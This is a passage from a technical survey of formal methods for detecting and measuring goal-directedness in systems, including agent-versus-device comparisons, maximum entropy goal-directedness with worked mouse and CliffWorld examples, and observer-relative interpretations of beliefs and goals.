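The straight path's difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The inefficient 66-step route gives even higher odds, almost 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon it leads to is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps.

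Circling favours the device explanation because it is repetitive. The observer has to learn the device's responses from the path, and starts by giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If a situation has occurred $n$ times and the same move has followed each time, the probability of that move the next time is $(n+1)/(n+4)$, so the moves soon become easy to predict when a few situations keep recurring. But for an agent that wants a balloon, much of the circling is a mistake.

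In the random case, the method gives a 92% probability of a device, which is reasonable because moving at random is simple behaviour for a device. But a uniform guess at each step would have a negative log likelihood of $100 \ln 4 = 138.6$, lower than that of either description. The method picks the better of the two descriptions, even if both are worse than guessing.

### What the priors decide

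The path that changes direction shows how much the result can depend on the prior. The agent's figure of 30.3 comes from a prior under which the agent may change its goal with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. Without that possibility, the figure is 92.1 and the device fits the path much better. The assumption is sensible because people do change their minds, but it switches the classification of the same path from device to agent.

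The result also depends on the list of goals, which contains only balloons. Avoiding walls is not on the list, though Orseau and colleagues note that one might be tempted to say that the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls". They think the temptation fades once we notice the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The rule is indeed short, but the agent description would have lost by less with a longer list of goals.

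A more general version needs a prior over all computable devices and goals. One candidate is Solomonoff's prior, which gives a description of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Under this prior, we can turn any agent into a device by adding a general-purpose planning program to its goal. The program has a fixed length, so the device description is never more than a fixed number of bits longer than the agent description, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a prior that also penalises computing time. But this prior counts the time devices spend planning and not the time agents do, so everything may look like an agent. To correct for this, they propose giving goals a smaller weight, such as $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. They offer the factor of 2 as an example and don't derive it, so how to weight goals against rules remains a choice.

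Simplicity also can't be relied on to find the right goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. A mouse that always heads for the cheese might like cheese and plan well. But its planner might also head for cheese whatever the reward function, or the mouse might hate cheese and have a planner that always chooses the worst action. They argue that some of these degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit, because describing them takes little more than describing the policy. A realistic account of a human's biases and preferences would be more complex. Watching the same creature in more environments need not help, since reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves its behaviour the same in all of them.

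Orseau and colleagues avoid this by fixing the planner in advance. They assume that an agent knows the best moves and usually makes them. This assumption about rationality is reasonable for a triangle on a grid, but behaviour alone cannot confirm it.

Simon McGregor, a co-author of the 2018 paper, has since helped to develop a more sceptical view. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system only by how its outputs depend on its past inputs and outputs, and pair it with an environment in which some event counts as success. Here too, every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some pairing of environment and goal, and they prove that no non-deterministic policy is. They question whether anyone can tell agents and non-agents apart in principle. Given this result, comparing goals with rules can show that a goal describes a system more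 efficiently for an observer with certain priors, but not that one system has a goal and another lacks one.

A related method does without a list of goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* compares two ways of producing a policy. One is to draw a reward function at random and find a near-optimal policy for it, and the other is to draw the policy itself at random. The score is

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random reward function})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}.$$

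To estimate this ratio, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on policies from 10,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. Half the policies were optimal for some reward function and half were random. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state when it could move. Policies with high scores stayed less often and could reach more states. The ratio can pick out behaviour that optimisation tends to produce, but it doesn't identify the goal.

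### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues keep the explicit goal but drop the comparison with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance we can predict a policy by assuming that it optimises a given utility function $\mathcal{U}$.

A utility function alone predicts only perfect behaviour, so the measure needs a model of imperfect agents. MacDermott and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, by which we should choose the most random distribution that is consistent with what we know. Gleave and Toyer give one justification: if an adversary can choose the truth from everything consistent with our knowledge, this choice keeps our expected prediction error as low as possible. What we suppose here is only that the policy achieves an expected utility of $u$. The model is therefore the most random policy that does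 so:

$$\Pi_{\mathcal{U},u} = \underset{\pi':\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\mathcal{U}] = u}{\arg\max}\; H_{\pi'}(D \,\|\, \mathrm{Pa}_D).$$

Here $D$ stands for the decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ for what the system observes before each one, and $H$ for the entropy of the decisions given those observations. Collecting these policies for every attainable $u$ gives the maximum-entropy policy set, $\Pi_{\mathcal{U}}$, which covers every level of competence from the worst to the best. The score comes from whichever member of the set predicts the actual policy $\pi$ best:

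$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\mathcal{U}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right],$$

where $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The second logarithm is what a uniform guess would achieve.

Consider again the mouse that sees where the cheese is and heads for it with probability 0.8. Let its utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With a single decision, the maximum-entropy policies choose each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}]}$. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly they favour the better option. Such a policy heads for the cheese with probability

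$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 0.8 when $\beta = \log 2$. That matches the mouse exactly, so its MEG is 0.19, the whole advantage over guessing that comes from knowing its habits. A mouse that always gets the cheese has $\beta = \infty$ and scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

The cheese hypothesis may not explain everything predictable about a mouse. Suppose another mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.95 when it is on the right and 0.65 when it is on the left. It succeeds 80% of the time on average, and the best cheese-seeking model still predicts 0.8 on both sides, so MEG is again 0.19. But someone who knew both probabilities could beat chance by 0.27. The extra 0.08 comes from the mouse's bias towards the right, which the goal of reaching the cheese doesn't explain.

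### Scale, bounds and influence

Utility functions have no natural unit, so doubling every utility shouldn't change how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott and colleagues prove that neither doubling the utilities nor adding a constant to them changes MEG. If we double $\mathcal{U}$, the policies that attain a given level of success stay the same, and the best-fitting $\beta$ is half as large.

Unlike MEG, the method it is based on, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, gives results that depend on the scale of the utilities if one inserts a known utility function into its formula with $\beta$ fixed at 1. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utilities lowers the cross-entropy from 0.13 to 0.018, so the mouse looks more goal-directed. For a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the same change raises the cross-entropy from 0.53 to 0.82, which is worse than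 guessing, because the model predicts far fewer mistakes than the mouse makes.

MEG is never negative, since the uniform policy is always in the set. Its upper bound is the sum of $\log|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ over all decisions, and a policy reaches it by being the only optimal one. If other policies do equally well, the score is lower, because success is then more likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as an amount of evidence. Ten trials with the 0.8 mouse give about 1.9 on average, or odds of 7 to 1 over chance, while ten with the perfect mouse give 6.9, or about 1,000 to 1. Longer tasks with more options allow higher scores, so scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare.

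A uniformly random policy always has a MEG of zero, which seems wrong for some systems with poor memories. McGregor and colleagues use the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory, to show that a random policy can be the only optimal one for a system that cannot remember. Suppose a driver needs to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has gone by. Always turning off fails, and so does never turning off. Flipping a fair coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, and every other memoryless rule does worse. The driver who flips the coin has a MEG of zero despite pursuing the exit as well as a driver without memory can.

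MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any utility function whose value its decisions cannot affect. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the uniform policy. The policy set therefore contains only the uniform policy, so the goal predicts the system's decisions no better than random guessing.

### When nobody knows the goal

We often suspect that a system has a goal but can't say which. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases they take a class of utility functions and use the highest MEG of any member. One can also choose a set of target variables, $T$, and allow every utility function over their values.

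For the mouse, let $T$ be whether it gets the cheese. Because scale and constants don't matter, there are only three utility functions: one that favours cheese, one that favours its absence, and one that is indifferent. A target can also include things the system doesn't control, provided it includes something the system does. If the target covers both the cheese's position and whether the mouse eats, the utility function can value cheese on the right more than cheese on the left, and the biased mouse's score rises from 0.19 to 0.27. For a system that takes instructions, the target similarly needs to include the instructions, because what the system pursues depends on them.

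To compute MEG in a Markov decision process, MacDermott and colleagues use soft value iteration, an algorithm by Brian Ziebart. It starts at the last step and works backwards, giving each action a value that combines its immediate utility with what can follow:

$$Q_t(d \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{d'} e^{\beta Q_{t+1}(d' \mid S_{t+1})} \;\middle|\; d, s\right].$$

For a large positive $\beta$, the second term is close to the value of the best next action, and for a smaller positive $\beta$ it is increased more by having several good options. The model policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_t}$. For positive $\beta$, this policy maximises expected utility plus $1/\beta$ times entropy, which has the form of a negative free energy.

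It remains to find the best $\beta$. The slope of the predictive accuracy with respect to $\beta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\mathcal{U}],$$

the difference between how well the real policy does and how well the model does. The algorithm raises $\beta$ while the model does worse than the real policy and lowers it while the model does better. For the 0.8 mouse, whose expected utility is 0.6, it starts at $\beta = 0$ with a model whose expected utility is 0, and settles at $\log 2$, where the model's is also 0.6. Because the accuracy has a single peak, the algorithm can't get stuck at a lower one.

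When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the utilities at the same time, typically by training a neural network to represent them. This search can miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG. Both versions also require running policies in the environment. Recorded behaviour can replace the real policy, but researchers still have to find out what the model policies would achieve.

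### Wind, a cliff and a moving target

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent an extra square up. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-utility version, they used a small neural network that gives each state a utility.

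In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy for each size.

| Goal squares | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the known-utility score falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. Their figures mostly fit this, but the score rises again when the goal grows from three squares to four, so a larger goal does not always leave each move less constrained. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the real reward function does.

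The first row shows that the warning about lower bounds matters in practice. The real reward function is itself a utility function over states, so a complete search over such functions should have found a score of at least 37.8, but the average score found was 34.3.

Their other experiment made the policy choose at random some of the time.

| Random actions | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
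|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

The score for the real reward function falls from 37.8 for the optimal policy to 2.4 when only one action in ten is random. That is a surprisingly large drop for such a small change, and the unknown-utility score of 26.1 shows that the policy's behaviour is still highly predictable.

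A likely reason is that the mistakes don't fit the maximum-entropy model. Under that model, mistakes are rarer when they lose more utility, but random actions are as common at the edge of a cliff as anywhere else. Suppose a policy makes two choices between a better and a worse option, with ten times as much at stake in one as in the other, and chooses wrongly 10% of the time in both. Predicting its choices from their actual frequencies gains 0.74 nats over chance, but the model with the best single $\beta$ gains only 0.46. In CliffWorld, where the stakes vary along a whole path, the mismatch may be much larger. A low known-utility score can therefore mean that the system has another goal, or that it has this one and makes mistakes that don't fit the model.

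### Means, ends and reliable failure

If a mouse eats cheese in order to be full an hour later, is cheese its goal? MEG cannot separate the two. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the variables $S$ make the decisions $D$ independent of the target $T$ once their values are known, then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D).$$

Suppose the mouse cares only about being full, which has a utility of 1, and will be full with probability 0.9 if it eats and 0.1 if it doesn't. Eating then has an expected utility of 0.9, and not eating has 0.1. A utility function that assigns those values to eating and not eating gives every policy the same expected utility as the original, so it generates the same model policies and predictions. The general proof uses the same construction for any $S$ and $T$. MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate targets pseudo-terminal goals because they look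 just like terminal ones.

The result doesn't cover every means to an end. The mouse has to reach the square with the cheese to eat, but it goes left and right equally often, so its position alone scores zero as a target. The theorem doesn't apply because the cheese's location affects both the mouse's choice and whether it eats, so the two remain connected even when the mouse's position is known.

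An evaluator worried about a system's goals for next year can look for evidence in what it brings about tomorrow, provided tomorrow's variables capture everything through which its actions affect next year. But a high score doesn't show which of the two outcomes the system would give up if tomorrow's no longer affected next year's. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues can show this, because it removes that effect.

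MEG also treats reliable failure like reliable success. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has $\beta = -\infty$ and scores 0.69, as much as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the ground that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and always missing the cheese is no accident. They add that one could multiply the score by the sign of

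$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{uniform}}[\mathcal{U}],$$

so that a policy that does worse than chance gets a negative score. This helps when the utility function is known. When it is unknown, the sign usually changes nothing, because the class of candidates will contain the reverse of each utility function, and the highest score will be the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner shows why behaviour can't determine the sign of $\beta$. An agent with a negative $\beta$ that loves cheese has the same policy as an agent with a positive $\beta$ that hates it. We naturally prefer the second description because we make the sensible assumption that an agent that understands its situation perfectly won't always do the opposite of what it wants.

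### Which variables and which situations

The choice of target can decide the result. If the target is made up of the system's own actions, "do what I do" again counts as a goal, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues note that, for this reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little.

Leaving actions out of the target variables does stop some behaviour from counting as goal-directed. A policy that always switches between two rooms, starting in either with equal probability, spends half its time in each, as a random policy does. No utility function over rooms predicts it better than chance, so it scores zero. But if the target includes the pair of rooms before and after each move, the pair reveals the action. The utility function can then reward switching, and the score rises to the maximum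 of 0.69 per move. Anyone who uses MEG has to check for this, which is harder in a realistic environment, where many variables record what a system has just done.

If the target is too narrow, a system may score low because it pursues something that nobody thought to measure. Results may also change if a variable has two values instead of many. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence that particular variables provide, so a low score does not prove that a system lacks goals.

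The score also depends on the situations that a policy encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may get very different scores, because that move can take them to different parts of the environment. A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar surroundings may also fail elsewhere, as the goal of finding cheese would for the network that learned to find lamps.

Even the right goal may not be enough to predict what happens after an intervention. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and always maximises good outcomes according to its own model of the world. In the patients it has dealt with, treatment 1 works 60% of the time and treatment 0 works 40% of the time. Now some patients take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct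 two internal models that agree on everything observed so far, including how outcomes vary with blood pressure under each treatment. They disagree about patients on the second drug:

| Internal model | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| B | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Even an observer who knows the AI's goal, and knows that the AI pursues it perfectly, can't tell what it will do. Past behaviour does narrow the possible range of treatment 1's expected advantage, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which such bounds rule out a decision. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet when the new circumstance was already common in the old environment. Their result limits any test based on behaviour alone, including the agent–device contest, and is a reason to look at a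 system's beliefs as well as its goals.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Their case against MEG includes three variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so every strategy is optimal and wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

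This is true of a looser definition, on which a system has a goal if its behaviour is optimal for that goal, but not of MEG. Without cheese, every policy has the same expected utility, so the only model policy is the uniform one and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are equal in the sense that none of them provides any evidence of a desire for cheese. MEG always measures evidence relative to chance, so a zero means the same here as in any other case.

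The black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the zero-influence result applies, because the mouse's choices lead to different states that happen to have the same utility. MacDermott and colleagues state the result only for models with no causal path from the decision to the utility, and one could draw such a path here. But the proof requires only that all policies have the same expected utility, which they do here, so the mouse scores zero for the goal of ending up in the black hole. It could score higher for a different goal, such as one based on how long it takes to fall in.

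The third case replaces the mouse with a stone. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero-influence result may already deal with this case, and it does if the stone has no options or if its "choices" change nothing. But the case is more troublesome than they suggest, because a push could send the stone left or right, so a causal model may well include a variable for its movement with the values left, right and stay. The stone always stays. If the target is its position, a utility function that is highest at the middle square makes staying the only optimal choice, and the stone gets the maximum score of $\ln 3 = 1.10$. It even scores 0.41 for cheese, if the sign is ignored, because it avoids the cheese more reliably than a random mover would.

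The stone raises the same problem as Dennett's lectern, and nothing in the formula excludes it. The score compares the stone with something that moves at random, so any object that stays put counts as strongly goal-directed. The modeller has to exclude the stone by deciding that it has no options. The test of Orseau and colleagues instead compares the goal-based explanation with devices, including the very simple device "always stay", which is a much stronger baseline than chance.

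Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each of which can see what the other decides. The causal graph then contains a loop, which the models behind MEG don't allow, and methods for analysing such games quickly come to require too much computation. One workaround is to treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment and measure only the first mouse. This means assuming that the second mouse wouldn't react if the first behaved differently. That assumption is plainly wrong for rivals, though it may be acceptable for mice that ignore each other.

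A zero from MEG leaves open whether a system had no interest in an outcome or no power over it. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, separate these. They wanted to distinguish intended from accidental collisions between autonomous cars and pedestrians. Their scope of agency, $\sigma$, is the gap between the highest and lowest probability of the event that any reasonable policy could achieve, and their intention-quotient, $\rho$, is where the actual policy falls within that gap:

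$$\sigma = P_{\max} - P_{\min}, \qquad \rho = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

The 0.8 mouse has a scope of 1 and a quotient of 0.8. With no cheese, or with a black hole on every side, the scope is zero and the quotient is undefined. Cano Córdoba and colleagues would then say there is not enough evidence, and would look at similar situations in which the system has more influence. For a mouse that searches an empty grid square by square, they would add cheese to the grid.

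## Views on which goals depend on the description

The tests described so far all depend on the modeller's choices, such as where to draw a Markov blanket, which variables to label as mechanisms, or which outcomes to treat as possible goals. Some researchers conclude that a system has a goal only under a particular description. The attribution can still be precise, because the question "Can we consistently describe this machine as having this goal and these beliefs?" has an exact answer, even if "Does this machine have a goal?" has none.

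### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduces the idea of an interpretation map. The paper defines a machine as anything with an internal state that changes, perhaps randomly, when an input arrives. An interpretation map $\psi$ assigns each internal state $m$ a probability distribution over some hidden variable. The map is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the distribution assigned to that state is the one obtained by updating the old distribution on the input using Bayes' rule.

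Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem whose state the decision-maker can't see directly. It has hidden states $h$, a reward $r(h,a)$, and a table $\kappa(h', i \mid h, a)$ of probabilities for the next hidden state and the next input after action $a$. Their machine produces an output $\omega(m)$ in each state, and it counts as solving the POMDP if two conditions hold. First, for every state $m'$ that can follow $m$ when input $i$ arrives,

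$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_h \kappa(h', i \mid h, \omega(m))\, \psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h, h''} \kappa(h'', i \mid h, \omega(m))\, \psi(h \mid m)},$$

unless the model gives that input a probability of zero. Second,

$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m)),$$

where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy for the POMDP, which chooses actions on the basis of current beliefs. Biehl and Virgo call the machine and the POMDP together an agent. The hidden states and rewards need to exist only in the description, and the machine never observes its rewards.

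A mechanical mouse with two internal states, A and B, shows how the check works. Before each trial, an experimenter places cheese on the left or right at random. The mouse then detects a smell from one side, which is the side with the cheese 80% of the time. A smell from the left puts the mouse in state A and a smell from the right puts it in state B, whichever state it was in before. It goes left in A and right in B.

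Let A stand for the belief that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8, and B for the belief that this probability is 0.2. After a smell from the left, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8,$$

which is the belief assigned to A, and a smell from the right likewise gives 0.2. If the reward is 1 for reaching the cheese, going left is worth 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. Both conditions hold, so we can consistently describe the mouse as wanting cheese.

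If the cheese tends to stay where it is, moving between trials with a probability of only 0.1, a second smell from the left should raise the probability that the cheese is on the left from 0.8 to 0.92. But the mouse is in state A after one smell or two. No other assignment of beliefs works either, because a smell from the left leads to A from both states. A and B would therefore have to carry the same belief, and then smells from opposite sides would have to lead to the same conclusion. So the description "solves the problem of cheese that tends to stay put" is false of this machine.

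Biehl and Virgo also give a richer example, built from a control problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. If the number is 0, the first of two possible inputs changes it to 0.25, as Bayes' rule requires. The machine's output switches at 0.1188, the same threshold as in Sondik's optimal policy.

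Dennett asks whether beliefs and goals improve our predictions, whereas this test checks whether they are consistent with what happens inside the machine. The beliefs can be consistent and still wrong. If a draught in another room carries smells to the wrong side, the mouse still passes the test. In the free-energy account, the model cannot contain such a mistake because it is derived from the actual environment. The test also does not depend on how the machine was made, so it applies as readily to a frozen policy as to one in training.

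### One machine, many interpretations

The mouse also passes if it is described as hating cheese and believing that its nose indicates the wrong side 80% of the time. When it smells cheese on the left, it concludes that the cheese is probably on the right and goes left to avoid it. It also passes trivially if its reward function is constant.

One construction works for every deterministic machine. The hidden state is a copy of the machine's own state and changes in the same way in response to inputs, and the reward function is the "do what I do" function. Both conditions then hold automatically.

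Randomness has the opposite effect. Virgo and colleagues show that a machine with finitely many states has only trivial interpretations unless some of its transitions are impossible. Suppose the mouse enters the wrong state once in a thousand trials. Either state can then follow either smell, so both must carry the same belief. An optimal policy would choose the same action in both, but the mouse doesn't, so no POMDP fits. It seems wrong that a rare fault should make so much difference. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that requiring exact Bayesian updating limits the scope of their definition.

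In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a looser kind of belief, a list of possibilities without probabilities. An observer first decides which combined states of a system and its environment are good. The system is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ of good combined states that the two never leave once they are in it. The belief assigned to an internal state is the set of environmental states that $R$ pairs with it. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently, so we can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment.

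A thermostat might alternate between "on" when the room is at 19 °C and "off" when it is at 20 °C. If the observer counts both temperatures as good, "on" represents the belief that the room is at 19 °C. A doorstop can also be interpreted as having a belief, but it has only one state, so its belief never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, with an internal state that changes in complicated ways as clues rule out suspects. Virgo and colleagues regard the doorstop's interpretation as trivial and the detective's as informative, though they do not yet have a measure of the difference.

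An observer has to choose which system to treat as an agent, what it is trying to do, and how it is doing it. On one view, these choices are not properties of the system, though the patterns in its behaviour that make an interpretation possible are. Its proponents suggest that studying every possible choice at once, or scoring some choices as better than others, might remove the observer.

### The formal intentional stance

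In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) look only at outward behaviour. They pair a policy with a "teleo-environment", which is an environment together with a success event. The goal is to succeed at least once, and the system may never learn whether it has. If the policy is optimal for the teleo-environment, an observer may attribute to the system the corresponding "normative-epistemic state", a combination of beliefs and a goal. The observer attributes the beliefs and the goal together, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the environment as known and looks for the goal.

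The attributed beliefs update in an unusual way. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A would bring another success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where only action B brings success. It can't tell X from Y. An ordinary Bayesian would conclude that it is probably in X and choose A, which leaves its chance of at least one success at 90%. Choosing B raises that chance to 100%, because B succeeds whenever the first step has failed.

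The optimal system therefore acts as if it had learned that it has not yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues use the term value-laden filtering for Bayesian updating on the system's inputs and actions, plus the assumption of no success so far. They prove that if a teleo-environment is a permissible attribution now, the version updated in this way is permissible after the next step. An observer can use ordinary Bayesian updating instead by redefining the teleo-environment so that success can occur only once. The system's policy is the same under both accounts, but the beliefs attributed to it differ.

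The second paper contains the proofs. In it, McGregor and colleagues define a "transducer" as a probability distribution over the next output, together with a new transducer for each possible input and output. The definition refers to itself and has no starting case, but coinduction, a counterpart of mathematical induction for infinite objects, makes it rigorous. What remains of a policy after one step is itself a policy, so McGregor and colleagues can follow an attribution one step at a time.

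This paper also develops the theory of bounded cognition. A cognitive limit is a restricted set of policies, such as those that need at most ten memory states, and a system with that limit is rational if no policy in the set does better. Value-laden filtering still works if the set is closed under splicing. This means that if we change what one policy in the set does after a particular history to what another policy in the set would do after that history, the result is also in the set. Deterministic policies have this property, but policies with a fixed amount of memory generally don't.

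A correct attribution of a goal can become false when it is updated to describe the remaining task, as the example of the absent-minded driver shows. The driver wants to take the second exit but cannot remember whether the first has gone by, and so does best by flipping a coin at each exit. After the first exit, the remaining task is to take the next one, and the best memoryless policy for that task is always to turn off. But the driver still flips a coin, so the updated goal no longer fits the driver's behavior.

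McGregor and colleagues say that their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, a way to decide which permissible attributions are better. They suspect that bounded cognition could provide one. Their framework also can't distinguish believing that a jar contains seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, since both beliefs describe the same state of the world.

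### Agency relative to a reference frame

Abel and colleagues extend the argument from goals to agency as a whole. They start from Barandiaran and co-authors' definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that an observer must make a commitment before judging each property, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

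The most familiar choice of description is where to draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. In Niels Bohr's example, we can count a stick in a person's hand as part of the person or part of the surroundings. In a learning program, we can likewise place the random number generator inside or outside the agent. This choice can change the result of Biehl and Virgo's test. The mouse with the rare fault fails if the source of the fault is inside it, but if we treat the fault as another input, the mouse is deterministic and passes.

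A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its action, whereas a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues use the causal test of Kenton and colleagues to make this difference precise, but the test's result depends on which variables the model includes. We can also describe a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C as having 20 °C as its goal. Ruling this out requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, and adopting that principle is another commitment. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour count, as the causal test showed.

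Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, but their examples don't support a claim that strong. A person's weight depends on whether we include their coat, but we usually have a good reason to include it or leave it out. They describe their case as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work. They suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle for choosing a frame.

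### How finely to describe a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard draw the strongest conclusion, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments concerns granularity. Suppose we describe a goal by the propositions that are true when a system achieves it, $S = \{p_1, \dots, p_n\}$. Adding another proposition gives a narrower goal, $S' = \{p_1, \dots, p_{n+1}\}$. A tennis player who wins a match may have wanted just to win, or to win within a certain time. A mouse that eats cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They argue that without a precise definition of the goal, it is very hard to say which description is right. They conclude that a measurement reveals only a relation between a system and the framework used to model it.

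Experiments can separate many of these alternatives. Suppose the mouse has cheddar on one side and brie on the other, swapped at random between trials. If it goes to the cheddar 80% of the time, the goal "cheddar" predicts its choices better than chance by 0.19 nats, while "any cheese" does no better than chance. Finer distinctions will always remain, but experiments can still rule out many goals. The argument that goals depend on the description has more force when the untested detail is important, as it was for the network that learned to find lamps when its trainers wanted it to find cheese.

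Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The further classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can realise the same goal in too many ways. But the weights determine what a network does, so running it on examples from both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned. The classifiers' failure therefore doesn't show that the weights lack this information.

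Their position is more moderate than the conclusion suggests. They accept that such measures can be useful, as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them in suitable settings.

### Fixed frames and fitted frames

An MEG score depends on the causal model and the goal, much as speed depends on the frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 is moving at 31 relative to the ground, and anyone who knows the frame can check either figure. Choosing a frame in which the passenger is at rest also fixes the speeds of the seats, the track and everyone else. Similarly, once someone has stated the causal model and the goal, the mouse that reaches its cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 whoever does the calculation, and another mouse may score zero with the same model and goal.

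A frame fitted to one system's behaviour doesn't constrain anything else in this way, as the mechanical mouse shows. There are 64 deterministic machines with two states, two smells and two moves, since each of the four combinations of state and smell can lead to either state, and each state can produce either move. Suppose we fix the frame in advance, so that the experimenter places the cheese at random, the smell is 80% reliable, and the reward is for reaching the cheese. Then only two machines pass Biehl and Virgo's test, and they differ only in which state we call A. If we can choose a new POMDP for each machine, all 64 pass.

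A measurement can be relative to a frame as long as the frame isn't chosen to fit the result. Looking inside the system doesn't by itself prevent such a choice. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, and that a definition should start from the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Yet every deterministic machine can pass Biehl and Virgo's test, which does examine internal states.

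### Frames that predict the effects of interventions

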